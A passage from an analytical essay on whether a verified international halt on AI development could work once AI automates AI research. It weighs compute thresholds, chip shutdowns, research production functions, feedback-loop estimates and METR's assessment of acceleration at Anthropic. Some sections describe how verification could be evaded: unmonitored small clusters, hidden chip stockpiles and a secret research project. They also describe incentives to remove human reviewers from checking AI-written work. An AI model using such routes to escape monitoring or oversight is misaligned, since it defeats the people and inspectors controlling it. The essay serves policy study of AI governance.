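Scher and colleagues assume lower precision and 50% use, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year. The middle row then becomes 4.8, 2.3 and 1.3 years.

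At every rate, the compute needed to train the capability first falls far enough for somebody to apply for permission to train it. That is manageable, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Some time later, a small cluster can do the training within a year. The run would be illegal, since it would still need far more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but it would take place on chips that nobody was monitoring. The period in which such training was illegal but inspectors had no routine way of detecting it would last several years at the slowest rate and about nine months at the fastest.

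Regulators could tighten the limits in response, but only to account for improvements they know about. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the compute threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. In urgent cases, the draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately, with the change lasting 30 days.

Lowering the cluster limit also adds little delay. Scher and colleagues mention halving it to eight H100s. That would delay the crossing by about seven and a half months if methods improve threefold a year, and by about two months if they improve sixtyfold. Inspectors would then have to find clusters half the size.

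All of this assumes that methods keep improving during the halt. A government can slow the improvement by banning the research when people do it, and most researchers will probably obey. Once models can do the research, they could do it in the data centres that stay open to serve ordinary customers. A model can read, write code, propose a new training method and test it on a small scale without starting a run that breaches the threshold. A shortage of chips for larger experiments would slow this work, though researchers disagree about how much.

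Some of the resulting methods would also reduce the computing needed to run models, so the same chips could support more automated researchers. The computing needed for a dangerous model could then keep falling even if no one broke the training ban. To stop that, governments would have to control inference as well. This seems the clearest reason to think automation changes what a halt requires, and it doesn't depend on AI research speeding up. Even if automated research only kept methods improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would stop protecting against this example model in about five or six years.

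That is still longer than the few years Carlsmith considers most valuable, but far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. Baker and colleagues think preventing violations involving a fixed capability *indefinitely* is probably not viable, because chips and methods both improve. They would use verification to monitor the most capable models while societies prepared defences against them. A limit that weakens after several years could still be useful for that purpose.

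### Switching the machines off

Governments could cut power to the chips, a blunter option than monitoring inference. An automated researcher stops working when its chips do, wherever copies of its weights may be. As a fallback, the draft agreement requires owners to switch off their chips if its technical body can't tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Barnett likewise describes a last resort in which states disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Inspectors would no longer have to work out which model was running or what it was for, which is the hardest part of verification.

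This option is more realistic because the industry is physically concentrated. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and Scher and colleagues note that its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires. Two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory.

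No improvement in AI research methods changes where chip factories and power lines are. A government could also stop the supply of chips without inspecting any computing. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which rivals could confirm independently, and they rate verifiably shutting down chip factories highly. They think such a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, depending on how soon it began, even without controls on existing chips or research. That estimate probably assumes that no model can do AI research yet, but even with such a model in circulation, a moratorium would still limit how many copies anyone could run.

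States could go further and dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to break out of the agreement. They decided against dismantling because they wanted people to keep the benefits of safe AI and thought tracking and monitoring would be sufficient.

This objection refutes the strongest version of the claim, that automation makes a halt physically impossible. If the states that host nearly all the chips are willing to switch them off, a halt is still physically possible.

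Automated research makes a halt more disruptive. The draft agreement is meant to be tolerable because hospitals, companies and ordinary users keep the models they already have. But at any site where inspectors can't tell an approved model from one that can do research, stopping the research means shutting down those services too. Barnett expects the economy, the military and daily life to become more dependent on AI, so a halt would cause more disruption with every year that governments waited. The stock of chips would also grow. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

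Hidden chips are a further problem. Barnett thinks that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. If a search missed 1% of the chips that Scher and colleagues believe smugglers had taken to China by late 2025, 1,000 to 10,000 H100s would remain. Those could do the thinking of roughly 320 to 3,200 researchers, assuming a model needs a thousand seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. The hidden project would have fewer chips for experiments than a frontier company has today, but everybody else's machines would be off, so even slow progress could put it ahead.

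In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that this kind of mistrust would make a pause fail, because each state would have to slow down while suspecting that its rival hadn't. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but not for enforcing them, because AI's ingredients are "distributed across the global economy" and nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. He is right about models, data and algorithms. He seems to understate how concentrated the most advanced chips still are, although he points out that China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors within a year of tighter American export controls.

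According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. An order like that needs no new verification technology, but it depends on a company obeying its own government, and the weights still exist afterwards.

A shutdown could also be temporary and give engineers time to build the monitoring that would let approved models run again. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two. If governments insisted on those controls before restoring the power, people could go three to seven years without the AI services that depend on those chips.

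## How much limiting compute would slow automated research

Governments that won't switch off every chip might still agree to switch off some, or to limit what people run on them. How much that would achieve depends on how much automated research slows down with less compute.

### Two uses for the same chips

AI researchers have always needed compute for experiments, mostly training runs that test an idea before researchers rely on it in a larger run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

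Automated research also needs compute to run the AI systems that do the research. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a new family of models, reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't have started above 1%, so it may still have been small after that growth. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, and guessed that it was still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

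If this share keeps growing, a compute cut will increasingly take away researchers as well as experiments.

### What a fivefold cut would do

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates what goes in to what comes out. A simple one for AI research is:

progress = labour<sup>*a*</sup> × compute<sup>*b*</sup>

Here "progress" is the pace at which methods improve, and "compute" is the computing power researchers have for experiments. The exponents *a* and *b* set how strongly each input affects progress. For example, if *b* is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the pace.

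As long as people do the research, cutting compute doesn't change the amount of labour. Dividing compute by five therefore divides the pace of research by 5<sup>*b*</sup>, or about 2.2 if *b* is 0.5.

Once AI systems do all the research, cutting a company's chips to a fifth also cuts the number of copies it can run to a fifth. This reduces both terms, so the pace falls by a factor of 5<sup>*a*+*b*</sup>. Losing four-fifths of the copies slows research less than making every copy think at a fifth of the speed, because copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 for thinking speed and half that for the number of copies, so *a* is 0.25. With *b* at 0.5, the pace then falls by a factor of 5<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 3.3. It would fall somewhat further if the shortage also forced the company to run slower or weaker models.

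Nobody has measured these exponents well, but the result for automated research is less sensitive to them. If *b* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and labour's exponent is half the remainder to account for duplication, a fivefold cut in compute slows human research by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1 and automated research by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a fivefold cut would return capacity only to its level of about 16 months earlier.

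Compute controls would gradually become more effective at slowing research as AI took over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which AI can do, and assumes that doing more of one task makes up only poorly for neglecting another. The model leaves out experiments and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers.

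Suppose those AI researchers supply ten times as much labour as the human staff. If they can do only 10% of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that a fivefold compute cut reduces research output by about 2%, because the tasks left to people were already limiting output. If they can do half of the tasks, output falls by a factor of 1.6, and if they can do 90%, by a factor of 3.7. So governments would become more able to control research through compute at roughly the same time as they became less able to control it through human researchers.

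### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The simple formula contains an assumption about how easily researchers can make up for lost experiments by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers with fewer chips can do nearly as well by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking soon becomes useless without more experiments to test the ideas it produces. If σ is 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions. The simple formula assumes that σ is 1.

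Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

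Another version of the estimate allows for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the best models. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace frontier experiments at all.

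The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the version that depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

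The dispute matters a lot for human research but much less for automated research. The table applies Whitfill and Wu's general formula to compute cuts of two sizes. It assumes that thinking and experiments start out equally important, and it ignores duplicated work.

| Who does the research | Slowdown from a fivefold compute cut | Slowdown from a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| People, σ = 2.58 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
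| People, σ = 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| People, σ = 0 | 5 times | 100 times |
| AI systems, any σ | 5 times | 100 times |

In the last row, the cut reduces thinking and experiments by the same proportion, so a company has no spare thinking to use in place of experiments. Duplication among the copies would reduce the effect to about 3.3 and 32 times with the exponents used earlier. Even so, this seems a strong reason to expect that governments could slow automated research by taking away chips, even without knowing σ.

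The table applies only to a cut in the total number of chips. A training compute threshold leaves the chips switched on, so how much it slows automated researchers depends on what they can learn from small experiments.

### What small experiments can find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible if nobody could have used more than eight H100 GPUs.

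The transformer's inventors, for example, used one machine with eight chips, and all the training runs in their paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could repeat them in less than two hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these required a lot of hardware to test.

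Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which is a problem for a halt that relies only on them. His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the actual compute used was higher. It has also been rising, by about two and a half times a year for innovations that needed a significant number of operations. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft agreement's upper limit for a training run. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it, and Barnett expects them to use it more sparingly if it becomes scarce.

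His hardware cap would also restrict automated researchers much more than human ones, because they would need chips to think as well as to run experiments. The people who invented the transformer needed chips only for experiments. At 75 copies per chip, eight H100s could run 600 copies of a model around the clock, matching the working hours of about 2,500 people. If each copy takes a thousand seconds to do what an expert does in one, all 600 together would do the work of only two or three experts, with no chips left for experiments.

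Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect compute limits to slow research more in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with an estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. At that scale, all the improvements they tested together made training less than ten times more efficient.

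They then trained transformers at a range of sizes, along with LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments. The trend, extended to 2023 training budgets, implied that the switch to early transformers alone had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. That switch and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

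If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress from new methods came from applying a few old ones with more and more compute. Training budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year. Freezing them would remove that source of progress, so estimates such as threefold a year would overstate how quickly a training threshold becomes less effective during a halt. At a very small scale of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, or 35% a year.

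But the draft agreement's thresholds are much higher than that. A developer using just under 10<sup>24</sup> operations would already have nearly all the benefit that transformers brought by 2023, and would lose only the gains from scaling further.

The evidence also relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, raises this problem and argues that better training data probably also explains much of the progress. Automated researchers might be able to improve data without larger training runs.

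Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues can both be true. People discovered the transformer using eight chips, and it became far more valuable at scale. It matters for a halt whether small experiments can show which methods will work well in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this is often hard to tell, since a method could look unimpressive or even harmful at first. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

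But Gundlach and colleagues themselves tested methods at several small sizes and extended the trend. If that approach is reliable enough to support their conclusion about transformers, automated researchers could use it to identify the next such method; otherwise, the 352-fold figure is in doubt.

A compute limit would also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they might find methods that get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

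DeepSeek offers a partial test, because American export controls limited its access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on better chips. The shortage didn't stop DeepSeek from making progress. But its most important methods worked best at scale, and it had far more than 16 chips.

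The draft agreement would leave many large models in use, so a violator could also try to distil them, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Distillation would bring existing capabilities within reach of smaller clusters, although it wouldn't by itself produce a model better than the original.

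### Partial caps, severe caps and shutdowns

A training threshold on its own would probably slow automated research the least. It would stop developers from scaling up existing methods and from testing new ones at full size. The automated researchers would keep running, and judging by Barnett's catalogue, they could still find many useful methods.

Cutting the number of chips fivefold would have a more predictable effect. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, and the cut slows the work by a factor of 3.3, they would improve by about 39% a year. A hundredfold improvement would then take 14 years instead of a little over four.

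That assumes automation hasn't already sped research up. If automation had made progress ten times faster, a fivefold cut in compute would still leave progress three times faster than before automation. By the same formula, governments would need to cut compute about 22-fold to cancel the speed-up, which would return the world's computing capacity to its level two and a half years earlier. Eth and Davidson also point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a fixed cut would lose some of its effect over time.

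A moderate cut in compute could also slow research less than the formula implies, because a company would first give up the AI copies that contributed least. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. When extra copies add so little, removing their chips does little to slow research. More capable agents would probably level off later, and a cut would then slow research more.

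With a hundredfold cut in compute, the formula gives a slowdown of about 32 times, so a year's progress would take about three decades. Nobody has observed AI research under anything like those conditions, so this figure is only a rough guide. If so few AI copies remained that people could again contribute more than the machines, companies would go back to relying on people, and progress would fall only to the pace those people could manage with the remaining chips. Restrictions on human researchers would then regain some of the effect they had lost to automation.

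A complete shutdown would stop automated research whatever the exponents are, though people could still think and write. With a σ of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's formula implies that they would keep working at about a third of their former pace without any chips, which is hard to believe of a field that depends so heavily on experiments. With a σ of 1 or less, the formula implies that progress would stop.

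The formula also gives a rough estimate of how fast a hidden project could progress during a shutdown. With 1% of the chips a frontier company had before the shutdown, the project would work at about one thirty-second of that company's pace. Ten years of secret research would then achieve about as much as the company did in four months, unless each improvement helped the project find the next one faster.

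## Whether progress speeds up, and how much time that leaves

A hidden project with 1% of a company's former chips would progress slowly at first, but it would be improving the same AI systems that did its research. A company that nobody had stopped would be doing the same with a hundred times as many chips. Either could speed up if each improvement sped up work on the next one by more than the added difficulty slowed it down.

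### The feedback loop and its key number

Economists and AI forecasters express this contest as a single number, *r*. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For AI software, the input is all the research that anyone has done so far. The output is roughly how much useful work a given set of chips can do. (They convert a gain in capability into whatever gain in efficiency would help research by the same amount.)

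If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, they supply twice as much research labour each time their software becomes twice as efficient. But each doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so twice the labour finishes it in the same time. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much, and each doubling lasts twice as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, it takes 1.4 times as much, and each doubling is about 30% shorter than the one before.

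The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. A faster start would shorten every row in proportion.

| *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | Over 500 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 12 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.7 years |

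If *r* is 2, the fifth doubling comes nearly a year and a half in, and a government that became alarmed then would have three months before the tenth. If *r* is 1.2, it would have a little over a year between those doublings.

Human population grew this way for most of history. Davidson and colleagues point out that it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, and 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and found better ways to farm. That acceleration has ended, and Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration in AI to end too, as *r* falls below 1 near some physical limit. They don't claim to know how far away the limit is.

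To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubled every 12 months while cumulative research doubled every 15, *r* would be 1.25. This method gives about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Davidson and colleagues cite an overall estimate for AI of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate allows for gains in capability and for limited experimental compute. Eth and Davidson consider values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

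The second range runs from a thousandfold gain in under two years to one that takes five centuries. The data also come mostly from narrow fields with human researchers, and Eth and Davidson had to use the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would drive accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim.

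They are more confident about two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips (about 65%) and one in which AI and robots build more of them (about 80%). They put the chance that all three loops together accelerate at about 90%, because the loops reinforce each other. Governments can interrupt the chip loops at factories, which are large and few. The software loop needs no new hardware, so governments have fewer places to interrupt it.

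A high *r* would do little to speed up a hidden project that was short of chips. If a frontier company had been doubling its software efficiency every six months, a project working at one thirty-second of that pace would need 16 years for its first doubling. Even with *r* at 2, the second would take another 11 years. The danger of acceleration therefore comes mainly from companies and states that still have their data centres.

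### Why the last few tasks matter so much

The feedback loop runs at full strength only when AI does all of the research. Before then, the work that people still do limits the speed-up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about programs that could run only partly in parallel, and engineers now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

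Here *p* is the share of the original working time that went to tasks AI has taken over, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks are now done.

| Share automated | AI does its share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| *p* = 0.95 | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

Anthropic has reported this kind of bottleneck in its own engineering, where people have to review the growing amount of code that its models write. Suppose writing code once took 80% of a project's time and reviewing it took 20%. Even if models wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only five times faster. If the company then let AI do three-quarters of the reviewing, *p* would rise from 0.8 to 0.95 and the maximum speedup would rise to 20 times.

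A company gains more speed from automating the last fifth of the work than from automating the first four-fifths. It also has a growing reason to remove people from the steps where they check the models' work. Faster progress is a late warning for anyone considering a halt, because progress would at most double once AI had taken over half the work.

The law assumes that everyone keeps doing the same mix of tasks, which is too rigid. When code takes almost no effort to write, researchers can try things they wouldn't have bothered with before. But those extra attempts are usually worth less than the ones they would have made anyway, so counting lines of code or experiments can overstate the gain.

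### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most direct measurement of a real company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

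The figures covered both public and unreleased models. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR relied publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

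When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Neither explanation is obviously right, and 1.4 may be the better guide to how fast frontier models as a whole are improving.

METR guessed that AI help accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

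A doubling may sound modest for a company whose models write so much of its code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. The argument goes in three steps:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is the other. If compute supplied a third to a half of the old pace and hasn't sped up, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.
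2. Labour is only one input to better software, because researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up software by a factor of two to three takes four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts it at about tenfold by now, with a lot of uncertainty.

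Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold boost. Cotra compares it to working in a bubble where each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, a bigger gain than ten extra colleagues could provide.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold boost means AI has taken over at least 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on, even if it does that work instantly. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about the most important parts of training. Both could be true if AI does nearly all the work under close human direction. The boost to researchers could also be smaller than tenfold, because something else grew too.

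Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that the other factor is compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a production function with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half, and concludes that regulation limiting research compute would be more useful than METR's figure implies.

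Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for later models. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

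METR also criticised Anthropic's earlier public statement. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

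The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for accelerated progress, based on expected rather than observed progress.

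### What public benchmarks show

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its own index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. As of August 2026, then, progress in the best public models had sped up once, about two years earlier, and hadn't clearly done so again.

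An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested eight curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted the performance of later models. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also fitted well, so the study couldn't determine which pattern progress was following.

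Anthropic's models look different from the frontier as a whole. On Epoch AI's scale, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the second period to late July, when Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Fable 5, reduces the ratio to 1.5. So the public data point in the same direction as METR's estimate, though less strongly.

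In a comment on METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from large-scale training on reasoning, which OpenAI had benefited from a year earlier, rather than from AI coding assistants (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024). nostalgebraist argues that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's, since Anthropic's models showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had. Nobody credited coding assistants with OpenAI's jump, because they weren't good enough yet.

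If AI help were the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since it also uses its models heavily for research. Epoch AI's scores don't show clearly whether it did. OpenAI's main releases didn't speed up, gaining between 11 and 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. But its more expensive Pro versions gained about 21 a year between October 2025 and April 2026. Many of these scores also have a margin of error of about three points either way.

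METR's best reply comes from internal models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with no other change in pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

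Anthropic has very probably been improving its models faster than before. Whether AI help is the main reason is less certain. nostalgebraist attributes the speedup to a one-off gain from a new training method, which fits much of the public evidence, and METR's evidence against this explanation is mostly redacted. The next year should help show which explanation is right, because AI help should keep raising the pace, while a one-off gain would leave it where it is.

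### What could hold the acceleration back

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks the question of continued acceleration "still could go either way".

**Compute.** The strictest sceptics hold that thinking can't replace experiments, so faster growth in labour alone would hardly change the pace of progress. Davidson replies that this view is ruled out because progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled when only the growth in labour had sped up. But his reply assumes that growth in compute hadn't sped up too. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, Anthropic was also adding the compute they needed, and its record is much weaker evidence of what would happen on a fixed set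 of chips. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, or that the best new methods will appear only at larger scales of training.

Training time could also limit how much progress speeds up. If each new generation of models takes three months to train, ten generations take two and a half years, no matter how quickly AI systems think. Eth and Davidson expect better methods to shorten training runs as well. Better methods would do this if companies used the savings to finish sooner, but so far companies have mostly used them to train larger models.

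**Diminishing returns.** Each idea tends to be harder to find than the last, but *r* already includes this effect, so the objection holds only if *r* is below 1 or soon will be. According to Lorica, METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year is short compared with the ten doublings in the table.

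AI progress may not be speeding up on work that a computer can't check automatically. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check them. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. METR also measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how far its results apply to other tasks.

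But much of AI research is easy to check. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, for example. If progress sped up only in coding and mathematics, that might therefore still speed up much of AI research, even if models improved slowly at law or management. Decisions about which experiments are worth a month of a company's chips are much harder to score. If such decisions make up a fifth of researchers' work and AI never learns to make them, then by Amdahl's law the work can become at most five times faster.

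Even if the feedback loop fades, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast. So the sceptics could be right that there will be no explosion, and governments would still have far less time than they are used to.

### What a faster pace does to a negotiation

If governments take two years to negotiate a halt and development continues meanwhile, a doubled pace would produce four years' worth of progress at the old rate before they sign an agreement. A tenfold pace would produce twenty years' worth. If the pace is twice the old rate in the first year and four times the old rate in the second, the total is six years' worth.

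Arms-control agreements have usually taken longer than two years. American and Soviet negotiators opened the first strategic arms talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed the resulting agreements in May 1972. They reached agreement partly because each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, without inspectors. Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in November 1981, and inspectors made their first visits under the resulting INF Treaty in July 1988. The working group that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention started in 1980, and the convention took effect in 1997.

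| Precedent | Time taken | Progress at 1.4 times the old pace | At twice | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical halt negotiation | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| SALT, first talks to signature | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 5 years | 25 years |
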